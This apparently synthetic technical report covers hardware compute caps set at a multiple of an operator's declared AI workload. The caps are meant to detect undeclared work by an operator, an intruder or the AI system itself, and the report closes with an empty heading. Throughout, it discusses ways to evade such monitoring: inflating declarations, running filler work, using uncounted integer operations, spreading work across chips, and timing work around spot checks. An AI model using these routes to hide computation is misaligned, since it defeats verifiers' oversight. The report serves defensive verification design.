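# Hardware Limits on an AI System's Compute as a Check for Undeclared Functions

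## What the cap is and what it is meant to detect

A compute cap limits how much computation an AI system's hardware will do. In the form described here, the operator (the party that runs the system) declares what the system does and how much computation that takes, and the hardware allows no more than a fixed multiple of that amount. If the system reaches the limit, someone may have added work that the operator did not declare.

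Suppose the operator of a translation service declares that one chip runs one language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and processes at most 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. The hardware limits the chip to 1.5 times the computation this load needs. The service stays well below the limit for months, then starts hitting it every afternoon. The service may have gained customers, the operator may have switched to a larger model, or an intruder may be running a separate job on the chip. Hitting the limit gives the verifier, the party that checks the declaration, grounds to think that the declaration no longer fits, but it doesn't show which of these happened.

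The *declared function* is the task, model and workload that the operator has stated. *Functional expansion* is any work or ability beyond the declared function, whether added by the operator, an intruder or the system itself. The *baseline* is the computation that the declared function needs, in a stated unit over a stated period. The *compute cap* is the baseline multiplied by a factor called the *multiple*, or *k*. In the translation case, k is 1.5. A higher k means fewer false alarms but more room for hidden work.

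*Headroom* is the cap minus what the declared function uses, so it changes with traffic and is largest when the service is quiet. It also grows if the operator declares work but does not run it. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out how much hidden computation a power meter can rule out. They had to assume that the declared work ran, because a meter cannot confirm it.

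### The computation behind the baseline

AI computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a format that can hold fractions and very large values. FLOP counts the total number of operations, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. An AI accelerator is a chip that performs many of these operations in parallel. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that GPUs bring in roughly 80 percent of accelerator revenue.

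A chip's peak speed depends on the number format it is using. Kimpson and colleagues list the peaks of NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU: 19.5 trillion operations per second for 32-bit numbers on its general-purpose cores, 312 trillion for 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit integers. Integer operations are not FLOP, so a counter that registered only FLOP would miss undeclared work in 8-bit integers, the fastest of these formats.

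To produce an answer, a language model makes forward passes: the input goes through the model's layers once, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. That comes to 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 16 billion FLOP per token for the translation model. At 5,000 tokens a second the baseline is 80 trillion FLOP/s and the cap is 120 trillion, well under half of what an A100 can do with 16-bit numbers. (The rule of thumb leaves out attention, the step that relates tokens to one another. Its cost grows with the square of the text's length, and it matters little for short passages.)

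Inference, the use of a finished model, uses only forward passes. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to adjust every parameter and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so the total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Using this rule, Patel and Singh estimate that training Meta's Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Such formulas count the operations that the algorithm requires, but the chip may execute more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run that an operator reports as 10²⁵ FLOP, although the chips executed 1.5 times as many because they repeated some steps to save memory. If a verifier calculated the baseline from the formula and the hardware counted executed operations, that gap alone would use up a cap of 1.5 times the baseline, even with no undeclared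 function running.

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole input in parallel, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. In decode, it produces the output one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token, so decode spends most of its time moving data. *The Cost of Context* (2026) reports that prefill therefore draws a lot of power for a short time, while decode draws less over many steps.

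Patel and Singh use a standard formula for this, the roofline model, in which the attainable rate is

min(*P*, *B* × *I*),

where *P* is the chip's peak rate, *B* is the speed of its memory in bytes per second and *I* is the number of FLOP it does per byte fetched. For a single user with 16-bit parameters, each parameter takes 2 bytes and serves for 2 FLOP, so *I* is about 1. An A100 with memory that delivers about 2 trillion bytes per second then manages some 2 trillion FLOP/s in decode, less than 1 percent of its peak. Operators raise the figure by handling many requests together, but a service that mostly decodes can still leave much of the arithmetic capacity idle. An added workload could use that capacity without slowing the service much, provided it made few demands on memory. This is one reason to tie the cap to the declared function: a limit near the chip's own peak would leave all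 the idle capacity open.

The period of the limit matters as much as its size. A rate cap limits work per second at every moment, while a cumulative cap limits total work over a longer window. Kimpson and colleagues write the rate as *F*(*t*) and the total over the window as *C* = ∫*F*(*t*)d*t*.

If translation traffic averages half its peak over a day, the declared work is about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a day. Over a full day, a rate cap of 120 trillion FLOP/s leaves room for another 6.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about twice the declared work. A cumulative cap of 1.5 times the declared daily total leaves only 1.7 × 10¹⁸. But a cumulative cap alone would let an undeclared job run at the chip's full speed for about an hour and a half each night, which may be all an intruder needs. A system could use both, with the rate cap limiting short bursts and the cumulative cap limiting the daily total.

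### Kinds of functional expansion

The five kinds of expansion below add very different amounts of computation. The figures are calculated from the translation example, with the service at its busiest.

| Expansion | Effect on computation | Who might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| More output or longer reasoning per request | 2,000 tokens of reasoning added to a request of 200 tokens in and 200 out: six times the baseline | The operator by a changed setting, an intruder by crafted inputs, or the system itself |
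| A larger model | 12 billion parameters: exactly at the cap. 70 billion: nearly nine times the baseline | Mainly the operator |
| A second workload | Fits if it needs less than 40 trillion FLOP/s | The operator, an intruder, or a system that can start programs |
| Training on the same chip | About 70 million tokens a day fit under the cap for a model of the same size | Mainly the operator; also an intruder or a system with access to model weights |
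| New behaviour at the same cost | None | Any of them |

A replacement model with 11 billion parameters would pass, and so would a modest amount of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small body of text). New behaviour that uses the same amount of compute, such as a translator slanting certain passages, does not change the count.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes an experiment on a real GPU in which training was declared as inference. This is a natural choice because a chip bought to serve a model can usually train one too.

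*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study of ways to slow a GPU on command, considers an adversary that may be an AI agent, a human or both. The agent can execute code, interact with the operating system and rewrite its own kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU. The human may also have physical access to the chip. The study assumes that neither can alter the circuits that impose the limit.

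A cheating operator also has the advantage of writing the declaration. An operator who plans to run a second workload can overstate how much compute the first one needs and receive a higher cap. An intruder cannot do this without the operator's help, and an AI system that expands its own work cannot do it unless the verifier takes the declaration from the system. The cap is therefore a stronger check on intruders and such AI systems than on the operator.

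### Limits that resemble it

Legal training-compute thresholds also use FLOP, but they sort models into categories rather than stopping computation. The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, such thresholds are meant to determine which models face legal requirements such as reporting and evaluation. The scale also differs. The translation chip, running at its cap without a break, would need about 2,600 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

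Thresholds also depend on what developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical means of checking the reported figures. Ansari also relays four ways to get around a training threshold: fine-tuning, transferring abilities from a larger model, enlarging a model after its first training, and spending more computation when the model is in use. Once the operator deploys the model, the last two add work on the serving hardware, where a cap tied to the declared function would apply.

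Export limits apply to what a chip can do when it leaves the factory. A January 2026 US rule (Federal Register, 2026) moved licence applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau, such as NVIDIA's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips must score below 21,000 on a measure of processing performance and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials use these figures to decide how to treat the sale, but the figures do not limit how much compute a particular job may use on the chip afterwards.

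An off-switch disables a chip when an authority orders it or when a licence lapses. Ma and colleagues distinguish full-chip shutdown from their own mechanism, which reduces performance by degrees, because a shutdown also halts harmless work on the same chip. Some designs come close to a cumulative cap. Ansari describes one in which thousands of small circuits spread across a chip each hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and each halts part of the chip's logic when its allowance runs out. The essay site Keep the Future Human likewise proposes "metered inference or training", in which a governing party licenses a fixed amount of use. A licensing authority can choose such an allowance without knowing what the chip is for, whereas a cap of k times the baseline can be set only after someone has stated the declared function.

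### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "compute cap" has had several meanings. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, it is a ban on developing AI systems with more than a set amount of compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, use it for a physical limit on networking between chips. A chip could exchange data at full speed with a fixed group of pre-authorised partners and only slowly with any others. Training the largest models takes thousands of closely connected chips, so developers could not assemble the clusters they need. The scheme would not count operations or limit how much a single chip computes. Sastry and colleagues call all technical enforcement of this kind "highly speculative" and offer their examples as directions for research.

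*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a limit on operations called a tamper-proof FLOP cap. The hardware would track how much computation a chip has done and shut down or block further operations at a preset threshold. Manufacturers could build the tracking into new chips, or owners could add a secure module to existing ones. In the version the paper takes from earlier work by Petrie and others, a secure processor attaches a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording the computation that went into it. Adding up the receipts gives the total computation used to produce a finished model.

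They target very large training runs, and they acknowledge that a developer can evade the cap by splitting one run into many smaller ones that each stay under it. They respond that verification has to cover many machines together, perhaps with limits on cluster size or central licence servers.

The same caveat applies to a cap tied to a declared function. At its busiest, one translation chip has 40 trillion FLOP/s of headroom, and training Llama 3 8B at that rate would take about 570 years. An operator with 1,000 such chips could do it in seven months without any chip reaching its cap, if the work divided perfectly among them. Communication between chips would slow real training, but a verifier would still need to consider the chips' combined headroom, not just each chip's own.

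The declaration comes from another line of work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a secure processor beside the accelerator that receives a description of the intended workload. The processor can check the whole description before the work begins and then verify that the execution matches it, or it can receive the description in pieces and check at intervals. A companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), adds a rule under which this processor blocks any operation that would take a training run over a compute threshold. For the baseline, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains how to count the operations in declared work, either by formula from the model, data and code or by rerunning portions under software profilers or hardware counters.

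This report combines these separately published parts into a cap set at k times the compute a declared function needs, with a breach treated as the sign of functional expansion. No existing system combines them. The counting and blocking parts are also still proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect FLOP caps to need several years of research, and Ansari lists on-chip metering of computation among the mechanisms with no working prototype.

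## Setting the baseline and the multiple

A verifier needs a baseline and a multiple to set a compute cap. The example from here on is a chat assistant, a larger system than the translation service. Its operator declares that it runs one model with 70 billion parameters and processes 1,000 tokens per second, counting both input and output tokens.

### The baseline formula

The model is dense, which means that every parameter takes part in processing every token. With *N* parameters it needs about 2*N* FLOP per token, by the same rule as the translation model. (*CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for writing code, gives the derivation.) Multiplying by the token rate gives the baseline:

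2 × 70 billion × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

With k at 1.5, the cap is 2.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which leaves the service 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of headroom at its full declared load.

This leaves out attention. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling*, give the fuller cost of one token as

2*N* + 4*TLnd*,

where *T* is the number of tokens in the context (the text the model is working from), *L* is the number of layers, *n* is the number of attention heads in each layer and *d* is the width of a head. Heads are units that compute attention side by side. A model with 80 layers and 64 heads of width 128, the shape of Meta's Llama 2 70B, spends about 2.6 million FLOP on attention for every token of context. At 4,000 tokens of context this adds 7.5 percent to the cost, and at about 53,000 tokens it doubles it.

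Suppose the verifier uses 2*N* alone and users then start pasting in long documents. The service reaches a cap of 1.5 times the baseline when the average context passes 27,000 tokens, with the same model and the same number of tokens per second. The declaration therefore has to include context length. (When a model reads a document from the beginning, each token attends only to those before it, so the average *T* is half the document's length.)

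Mixture-of-experts models need a different *N*. Such a model splits part of each layer into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. According to *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025), Mixtral 8×7B uses two of its eight experts per token. Patel and Singh list it at 46.7 billion parameters in total and 12.9 billion active. Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend counting only active parameters in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A verifier who used the total would set Mixtral's baseline 3.6 times too high. The declaration should also include the number of experts each token uses, because an operator could raise that number without adding parameters.

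A verifier can also measure the baseline by running the declared workload. The choice of test prompts affects the measurement, because serving software often stores its results for a passage and reuses them when the passage recurs. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* that repeating identical prompts understated prefill energy by more than a factor of ten. A baseline measured with repeated prompts would cause false alarms once real users sent varied ones. The formula can instead set the baseline too high. If it counts every token in the request log but the software reuses stored results for half of them, the operator gets headroom for work the chip never does.

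The formula's result may also differ from the compute the hardware performs. For training runs, Erben and colleagues compare 6*ND* (*D* is the number of training tokens) with a second estimate, which multiplies the number of GPUs by their peak speed, the duration, and the fraction of peak achieved. They report that the two estimates usually agree, with differences of at most a factor of two where analysts had to guess some inputs. Their detailed calculation for the training of Llama 3.1 405B came out only about 6 percent above the formula's result. The verifier can avoid such mismatches by measuring the baseline with the same counter that will enforce the cap. The two parties also have to agree on what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for deciding which activities to include in a compute figure.

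### What fits in the headroom

The headroom of 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough to run a second model with 7 billion parameters at 5,000 tokens per second, or to train one, at 6*N* FLOP per token, on about 144 million tokens a day. Meta trained Llama 3 on roughly 100,000 times as much text as that, so this headroom suits fine-tuning rather than training from scratch.

These figures are idealised. The calculation leaves out attention and any repeated work in both jobs. It treats the assistant as running at exactly its declared rate all day, although in practice quiet hours would leave room for more work. It also treats the chips as having enough spare memory and the two jobs as not slowing each other down. Whether they do depends on what limits the chips' speed.

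### Baselines in FLOP, bytes, time and energy

*Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008) introduced the roofline model, which limits a program's speed by the chip's peak arithmetic rate and by the rate its memory can supply data. The two limits meet at the ridge point. Programs that do fewer operations per byte than the ridge point are limited by memory, and those that do more are limited by the arithmetic units. NVIDIA's H200 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so its ridge point is about 206 FLOP per byte.

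Suppose the assistant runs on two H200s. Its weights take 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, and during decode the chips read all of them to produce one token for each request in progress. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time for such a step as

max(*pN*/*B*, 2*Nb*/*C*),

where *p* is the number of bytes per parameter, *B* is the memory bandwidth, *C* is the peak arithmetic rate and *b* is the number of requests handled together (the batch). For the two chips, reading the weights takes 14.6 milliseconds. A single request would get at most 69 tokens per second, so the assistant needs a batch of about 15 to reach 1,000. The arithmetic time catches up with the reading time only at a batch of 206. At 1,000 tokens per second the assistant uses 7 percent of the chips' peak arithmetic, and even the cap is less than 11 percent of it.

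Larger batches help less with attention. The chips can read the weights once for all requests in a batch, but they must read a separate key-value cache, the stored record of earlier tokens, for each request. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains that reading these caches limits the speed of attention at any batch size. In the Llama 2 70B design, eight heads share each set of stored keys and values, so attention does about 8 FLOP per byte, far below the ridge.

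Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Memory Gap*, tested how much of a GPU's idle arithmetic capacity a second workload could use. On an H100, the attention step spent more than half its cycles waiting for data, even at the largest batches. When they ran copies of the same model side by side on the GPU, total throughput rose by 34 percent for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but by only 7.5 percent for one with 2.7 billion. An undeclared workload that also decodes text competes for the same memory, so it may not be able to use all of its headroom. Training and prefill would use more of it because they do more arithmetic per byte.

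It therefore matters whether the baseline is measured in FLOP/s or bytes per second. At 1,000 tokens per second, the assistant needs 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at any batch size, excluding attention, but its weight traffic falls from 9.3 trillion bytes per second at a batch of 15 to 1.4 trillion at a batch of 100. A cap on bytes would have to allow for the smallest batch, which would leave a lot of room for undeclared work whenever the operator used a larger one.

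Time is a poor unit for a service limited by memory access, because added arithmetic may not make its steps any longer. Operators use this spare capacity for speculative decoding, in which a process that needs less compute proposes several tokens ahead and the model checks them in one pass, keeping those it accepts. *EfficientRollout* (2026) uses this method during a form of training. Speculative decoding saves time but uses extra FLOP for each token kept, so an operator who turned it on could reach a FLOP cap without adding any function.

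Energy per token varies widely because it depends on both arithmetic and data movement. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates energy with a separate term for each. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran a 1-billion-parameter model on an H200, with 16 requests at a time and 4,000 tokens of context. Lengthening the answers from 10 to 512 tokens cut the energy per output token from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, because the fixed energy used to read the prompt was spread over more tokens. Ma, Afzal and colleagues cut energy per token more than twentyfold by raising the batch size from 1 to 32.

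The phases also differ in energy use. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that prefill added almost nothing to the energy of requests with hundreds of output tokens. But the FLOP formula assigns nearly the same compute to a token read as to a token written. A verifier who plans to enforce the cap through power delivery therefore needs a separate energy baseline, measured for the declared mix of prompt lengths, answer lengths and batch sizes.

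### The measuring window

A 4,000-token prompt takes at least 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to process. Two H200s running at their peak would process it in 0.28 seconds, at more than nine times the capped rate. Hardware that checked the rate every millisecond would interrupt every long prompt, while hardware that averaged the rate over ten seconds would let this prompt through.

Separate ten-second windows have a loophole. The operator can spend one full allowance at the end of a window and another at the start of the next, which doubles the burst. Network engineers avoid this with a rule called the token bucket. (Its tokens are credits and have nothing to do with text.) Credits flow into the bucket at a fixed rate *r* until it holds a maximum of *b*, and each operation uses one up. When the bucket is empty, work can continue only as fast as new credits arrive. Over any period of *t* seconds, whenever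 it starts, the total work cannot exceed

*b* + *rt*.

For the assistant, *r* is the cap of 2.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the bucket holds ten seconds' worth, the chips can run at their peak for about 1.2 seconds, long enough to process four 4,000-token prompts in a row. Over a day, this burst allowance adds about 0.01% to the permitted total. If the bucket held an hour's worth, the chips could run at their peak for seven minutes, long enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 million tokens. The bucket should therefore hold no more than the bursts in the declared traffic require.

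A second bucket can enforce the cumulative cap. It fills at k times the average load over the day, rather than k times the busiest load, and holds several hours' worth of credits so that the service can get through its peak. Each operation has to draw a credit from each bucket.

### Choosing k

Even without an undeclared function, the load varies by chance. Suppose requests to the assistant arrive independently, averaging one per second and 1,000 tokens each. Most are short and a few are long, and the standard deviation of their size is also 1,000 tokens. Over a window with *m* expected requests, the standard deviation of the total work is √(2/*m*) times the average, which is 18 percent for one minute and 6 percent for ten minutes.

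The table gives results calculated for this idealised service, assuming exponentially distributed request sizes. False alarms are windows in which the declared work alone exceeds the cap. The last two columns show how fast a hidden 7-billion-parameter model could run before average use reached the cap.

| k | False alarms, one-minute windows | False alarms, ten-minute windows | Hidden model, assistant at full load | Hidden model, assistant at half load |
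|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 400 a day | 6 a day | 1,000 tokens/s | 6,000 tokens/s |
| 1.2 | 200 a day | one in two weeks | 2,000 tokens/s | 7,000 tokens/s |
| 1.5 | 9 a day | practically none | 5,000 tokens/s | 10,000 tokens/s |
| 2 | one in ten months | practically none | 10,000 tokens/s | 15,000 tokens/s |

A longer window allows a lower k, but it delays detection and lets short jobs through. Real traffic would cause more false alarms than the table shows, because users tend to arrive together, for example after a news event. k also has to be high enough to allow for measurement error and changes in context length. For these reasons, a k of 1.5 is more realistic than 1.1, even with ten-minute windows.

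When the assistant is half idle, lowering k from 1.5 to 1.1 shrinks the room for a hidden model only from 10,000 to 6,000 tokens per second. Most of the remaining room comes from unused declared traffic, not from the multiple. A verifier could remove much of it by setting separate baselines for day and night. It could also issue credits for each token the assistant actually serves, but then the hardware would need a count of those tokens that the operator can't inflate.

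Engineers of real-time systems, such as the software that controls a car's brakes, set similar budgets. They work out a task's worst-case execution time, which is the longest it could take on a given processor with any permitted input. They do this by analysing the program, or by measuring how long it takes to run and adding a margin. The operating system can then stop a task that overruns. If the worst-case time is right, an overrun means something is faulty, since no permitted input could have caused it.

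A language model has no such natural bound, because the length of its answer isn't fixed in advance. The operator can impose a limit, such as 4,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. But the average request uses only 1,000 tokens in total, so a budget for the worst case would set k at 5 and leave headroom of four times the baseline. That budget would rarely raise a false alarm, but it would miss most expansions. The length limit is still useful on individual requests, where it would catch an assistant that had started to reason at much greater length.

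### A compute ratio in EU law

European regulators already use a compute ratio to decide whether a model has changed significantly. Under the AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can become the provider of a new model, with a provider's legal duties. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission will generally presume a significant change if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach that level.

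Compute is only an indicator here. The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines supply fallback thresholds, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

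The EU's AI Office had earlier proposed a fixed figure of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. That is one third of the training compute at which the office proposed to presume that a model is general-purpose. Llama 3 70B took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by Patel and Singh's estimate, and one third of that is 700 times the fixed figure. A ratio scales with the original model's training compute, just as a compute cap scales with the declared function.

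The EU rule is a precedent for treating a compute ratio as a sign of change, but it doesn't help much in choosing k because it compares one amount of training with another, while a cap compares ongoing use with a declared rate. The rule also has no clear time window. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't specify whether several smaller modifications count once they add up to a third. A compute cap has the same gap if the verifier sets only a short window, since small jobs spread over many days never reach the limit.

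### Inflated declarations

If an operator overstates the baseline by a factor *a*, the cap rises to *ak* times the true need. Declaring 1,500 tokens per second for the assistant instead of 1,000 raises the effective multiple from 1.5 to 2.25. The headroom rises to 1.75 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, two and a half times what an honest operator would get. The operator could also overstate context lengths or the number of simultaneous users per batch.

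The verifier can check some of this by calculation. The model file shows the number of parameters, layers and heads, although Erben and colleagues warn that developers may regard such details as trade secrets. Hardware figures are usually less sensitive, and the verifier can use a theoretical model to check whether they are plausible. Erdil's predictions for Llama 3 8B and 70B came within about a factor of two of the speeds that commercial services achieved, which is accurate enough to expose a threefold exaggeration but not one of 50 percent.

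The token rate is harder to check because it depends on customers. A verifier could grant the declared cap for a trial month and then lower it to match observed use. An operator who expected this could run filler work during the trial to keep measured use high. Comparing measured use with billing records would make that harder, at least for a service with outside customers.

### Efficiency gains and re-measuring

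An honest declaration also goes out of date. Suppose that a new version of the assistant does the same job with a third of the computation. Use falls to 4.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s while the cap stays at 2.1 × 10¹⁴, so the headroom grows from 7 × 10¹³ to 1.63 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 2.3-fold. In general, if the cost falls by a factor *g*, the headroom grows by a factor of

(*k* − 1/*g*) / (*k* − 1).

How quickly the baseline drifts depends on its unit. A baseline in FLOP drifts mainly when the operator redesigns or replaces the model, because serving software cannot shrink the 2*N* term while the dense model stays the same. A baseline in bytes, time or energy can drift with any software update. For example, storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the bytes read by three quarters but leaves the number of operations the same.

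Recent studies show that a single design change can substantially reduce a model's compute or energy use. Chen and colleagues cut both FLOP and memory use by more than half, compared with Llama 3's attention layout, at contexts of 128,000 tokens. Their models matched the original layout in quality, but the largest had only 1.2 billion parameters. Ma, Afzal and colleagues tested models with about 4 billion parameters that replace most attention layers with a running summary of fixed size. These models used 19 to 44 percent less energy than attention-based models on long prompts and up to 2.6 times less on long answers. These figures are for individual changes and can't be combined into a yearly rate of efficiency improvement.

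The verifier can base the re-measuring schedule on how much extra headroom it will tolerate. With k at 1.5, headroom grows by half when the compute used per token falls by a quarter. That would take about three months if compute per token fell threefold a year, and about five if it halved each year. A reasonable rule would be to re-measure every three months, and sooner if compute per token falls by a quarter or the operator changes the model, the number format or the serving software. The verifier needs to know compute per token because total use may fall only because the service has lost customers.

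After each measurement, the verifier sets the cap to k times the new baseline. An operator who wants to use the saved compute to serve more people can declare a higher token rate and show that the demand exists.

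## Counting operations with performance counters

A cap measured in FLOP needs hardware that keeps a running count of operations. Most processors already contain performance counters, which are registers that count events such as instructions executed or bytes moved. Chip makers include them so engineers can find out why a program runs slowly. To use them for a compute cap, a verifier has to convert their counts into FLOP.

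### From an event to a FLOP count

Software chooses an event by writing its code into a control register. Each time the event occurs, a circuit adds to the number in a second register. The software either reads that number at the start and end of a period and subtracts, or sets it to zero at the start and reads it at the end. It then multiplies the result by the number of operations each event represents.

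NVIDIA's *Measuring Workload Performance with Hardware Performance Counters* gives an example for Grace, the company's server CPU (a general-purpose processor that can work alongside GPUs). Two events, with codes 0x80C0 and 0x80C1, cover floating-point work in two kinds of instruction. Because these events count single operations, a user can get FLOP/s by recording both with a standard Linux tool, adding the counts and dividing by the time.

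On a GPU, most AI computation happens in matrix instructions, each of which does thousands of operations. Such an instruction multiplies a matrix of *m* rows and *k* columns by one of *k* rows and *n* columns, and adds the product to a running total. (This *k* is a matrix dimension, not the multiple.) Each of the *m* × *n* results takes *k* multiplications and *k* additions, so one instruction does

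2*mnk* FLOP.

A common instruction for 16-bit numbers on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs has *m* = 16, *n* = 8 and *k* = 16, so each execution performs 4,096 FLOP. The chat assistant would execute about 34 billion of these per second at its declared load of 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A verifier who read a count of 2.05 trillion after one minute would multiply by 4,096 and divide by 60 to recover the declared rate.

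The factor depends heavily on the instruction:

| Instruction on an NVIDIA GPU | Operations per instruction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary multiply-add, carried out by 32 threads at once | 64 |
| Matrix, 16 × 8 × 16, 16-bit numbers | 4,096 |
| Matrix, 16 × 8 × 32, 8-bit integers | 8,192 |
| Matrix, 16 × 8 × 32, 16-bit numbers with sparsity | 8,192 nominal, 4,096 executed |
| Large matrix instruction on the H100, 64 × 256 × 16, 16-bit numbers | 524,288 |

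Sparsity here means that two of every four weights are zero, so the chip can skip half the multiplications. The nominal operation count includes the skipped ones. If the verifier calculates the baseline from nominal operations and the hardware counts executed operations, the operator gets twice the intended cap.

A plain instruction count is nearly useless for a cap, because a program could switch from the small matrix instruction to the large one and do 128 times as much work per count. AMD's Instinct GPUs avoid part of this problem. *MI300 and MI200 series performance counters and metrics* lists separate counters for matrix multiply-add operations, which advance by one for every 512 operations, whatever the shape of the instruction. AMD's general instruction counts still need care, since AMD's description of the chips explains that some instructions run once for a whole group of 64 work-items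 (parallel threads), while others run for each work-item separately.

Registers also fill up. A 48-bit register can count to about 281 trillion. If one register counted every FLOP the assistant performed, it would return to zero after two seconds, while a register that counted the 4,096-FLOP instructions would last more than two hours. Software that reads the register in time can correct for one return to zero, but it cannot tell one from two. (Real GPUs spread the counting over many cores, so each register fills more slowly.)

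### Three sources of readings on a GPU

GPUs have management telemetry that is always on. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine of these readings, taken once per second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. All NVIDIA GPUs since the Pascal generation of 2016 provide these readings, and polling them does not measurably slow the workload.

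Researchers have trained classifiers on these readings to recognise types of work, but none of the nine readings is a count of operations. GPU utilisation is especially easy to misread because it gives the share of time during which at least one program was running on the GPU. The assistant could show nearly 100 percent utilisation while using 7 percent of the arithmetic capacity, and a second model on the same chip would hardly change the figure.

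NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager, a program for monitoring large numbers of GPUs, reads some of the hardware counters while normal work continues. It reports the fraction of clock cycles in which the matrix units were busy. Multiplying that fraction by the chip's peak rate gives an estimate of FLOP/s. For the assistant on its two H200s, the matrix units would be busy in about 7 percent of cycles at the declared load and 10.6 percent at the cap, if they did only useful work whenever they were busy.

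This estimate depends on the number format. The H200 handles 8-bit numbers at twice the speed of 16-bit ones, so the 3.5 percentage points between the load and the cap could allow 1.4 × 10¹⁴ hidden 8-bit operations per second instead of 7 × 10¹³ 16-bit ones. It also depends on clock speed, because a chip that runs at 80 percent of its top speed does 20 percent less work at the same fraction of busy cycles. AMD's *System Speed-of-Light* similarly warns that the company's profiler calculates some theoretical maximums from the highest clock speed the chip can reach, which may not be realistic for every workload.

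Profiling counters give the most detail. NVIDIA's Nsight Compute records them for one kernel at a time, and its *Profiling Guide* describes separate sections for memory use and for traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. A GPU can count only a limited number of events at once, so the profiler runs the same kernel several times, restoring the memory between runs and counting different events each time.

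WAVE, a 2026 system by Xu and colleagues, uses 24 of these counters to check the size of a language model. Its code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes a demonstration of how the FLOP in matrix kernels vary with a Llama model's width and number of layers. Its tests use claimed sizes of 0.75 and 1.25 times the true size to check whether the counters expose a false claim. One test also splits layers at random into smaller matrix operations, as an operator might do to make a large model look small. Splitting would do little to evade a compute cap, because the smaller operations add up to about the same total.

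According to Rahman and Tajdari, collecting WAVE's counters adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. The assistant's 1,000 tokens per second would fall to between 19 and 77. They present their own method as a lower-overhead alternative, but they attribute the overhead to Nsight Compute, which NVIDIA built for debugging kernels and not for continuous monitoring. The overhead therefore doesn't show that counting in hardware is slow. sept-usc's overhead test can help separate the profiler's overhead from that of the counters, because it can run the profiler with a single timing reading or with the full set of counters.

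The tool could still be used for spot checks. WAVE's size test generates only two tokens and checks the second. Profiling one second of the assistant's work each hour would add 12 to 53 seconds of running time, or at most 1.5 percent. But an intruder could wait until the check was over, so a continuous cap needs counters that stay on.

Performance counters also conflict with confidential computing, a mode in which the GPU protects data and programs from the owner of the machine. This mode would suit an operator who doesn't want to show its model to a verifier, but NVIDIA's H100 turns off its counters in this mode because they can leak information about the protected work. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which a program sharing the hardware used counters and timing to work out a model's architecture. A chip maker could reduce the conflict by keeping the count inside the chip and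 reporting only whether it had reached the cap.

### Maximum values set by a licence

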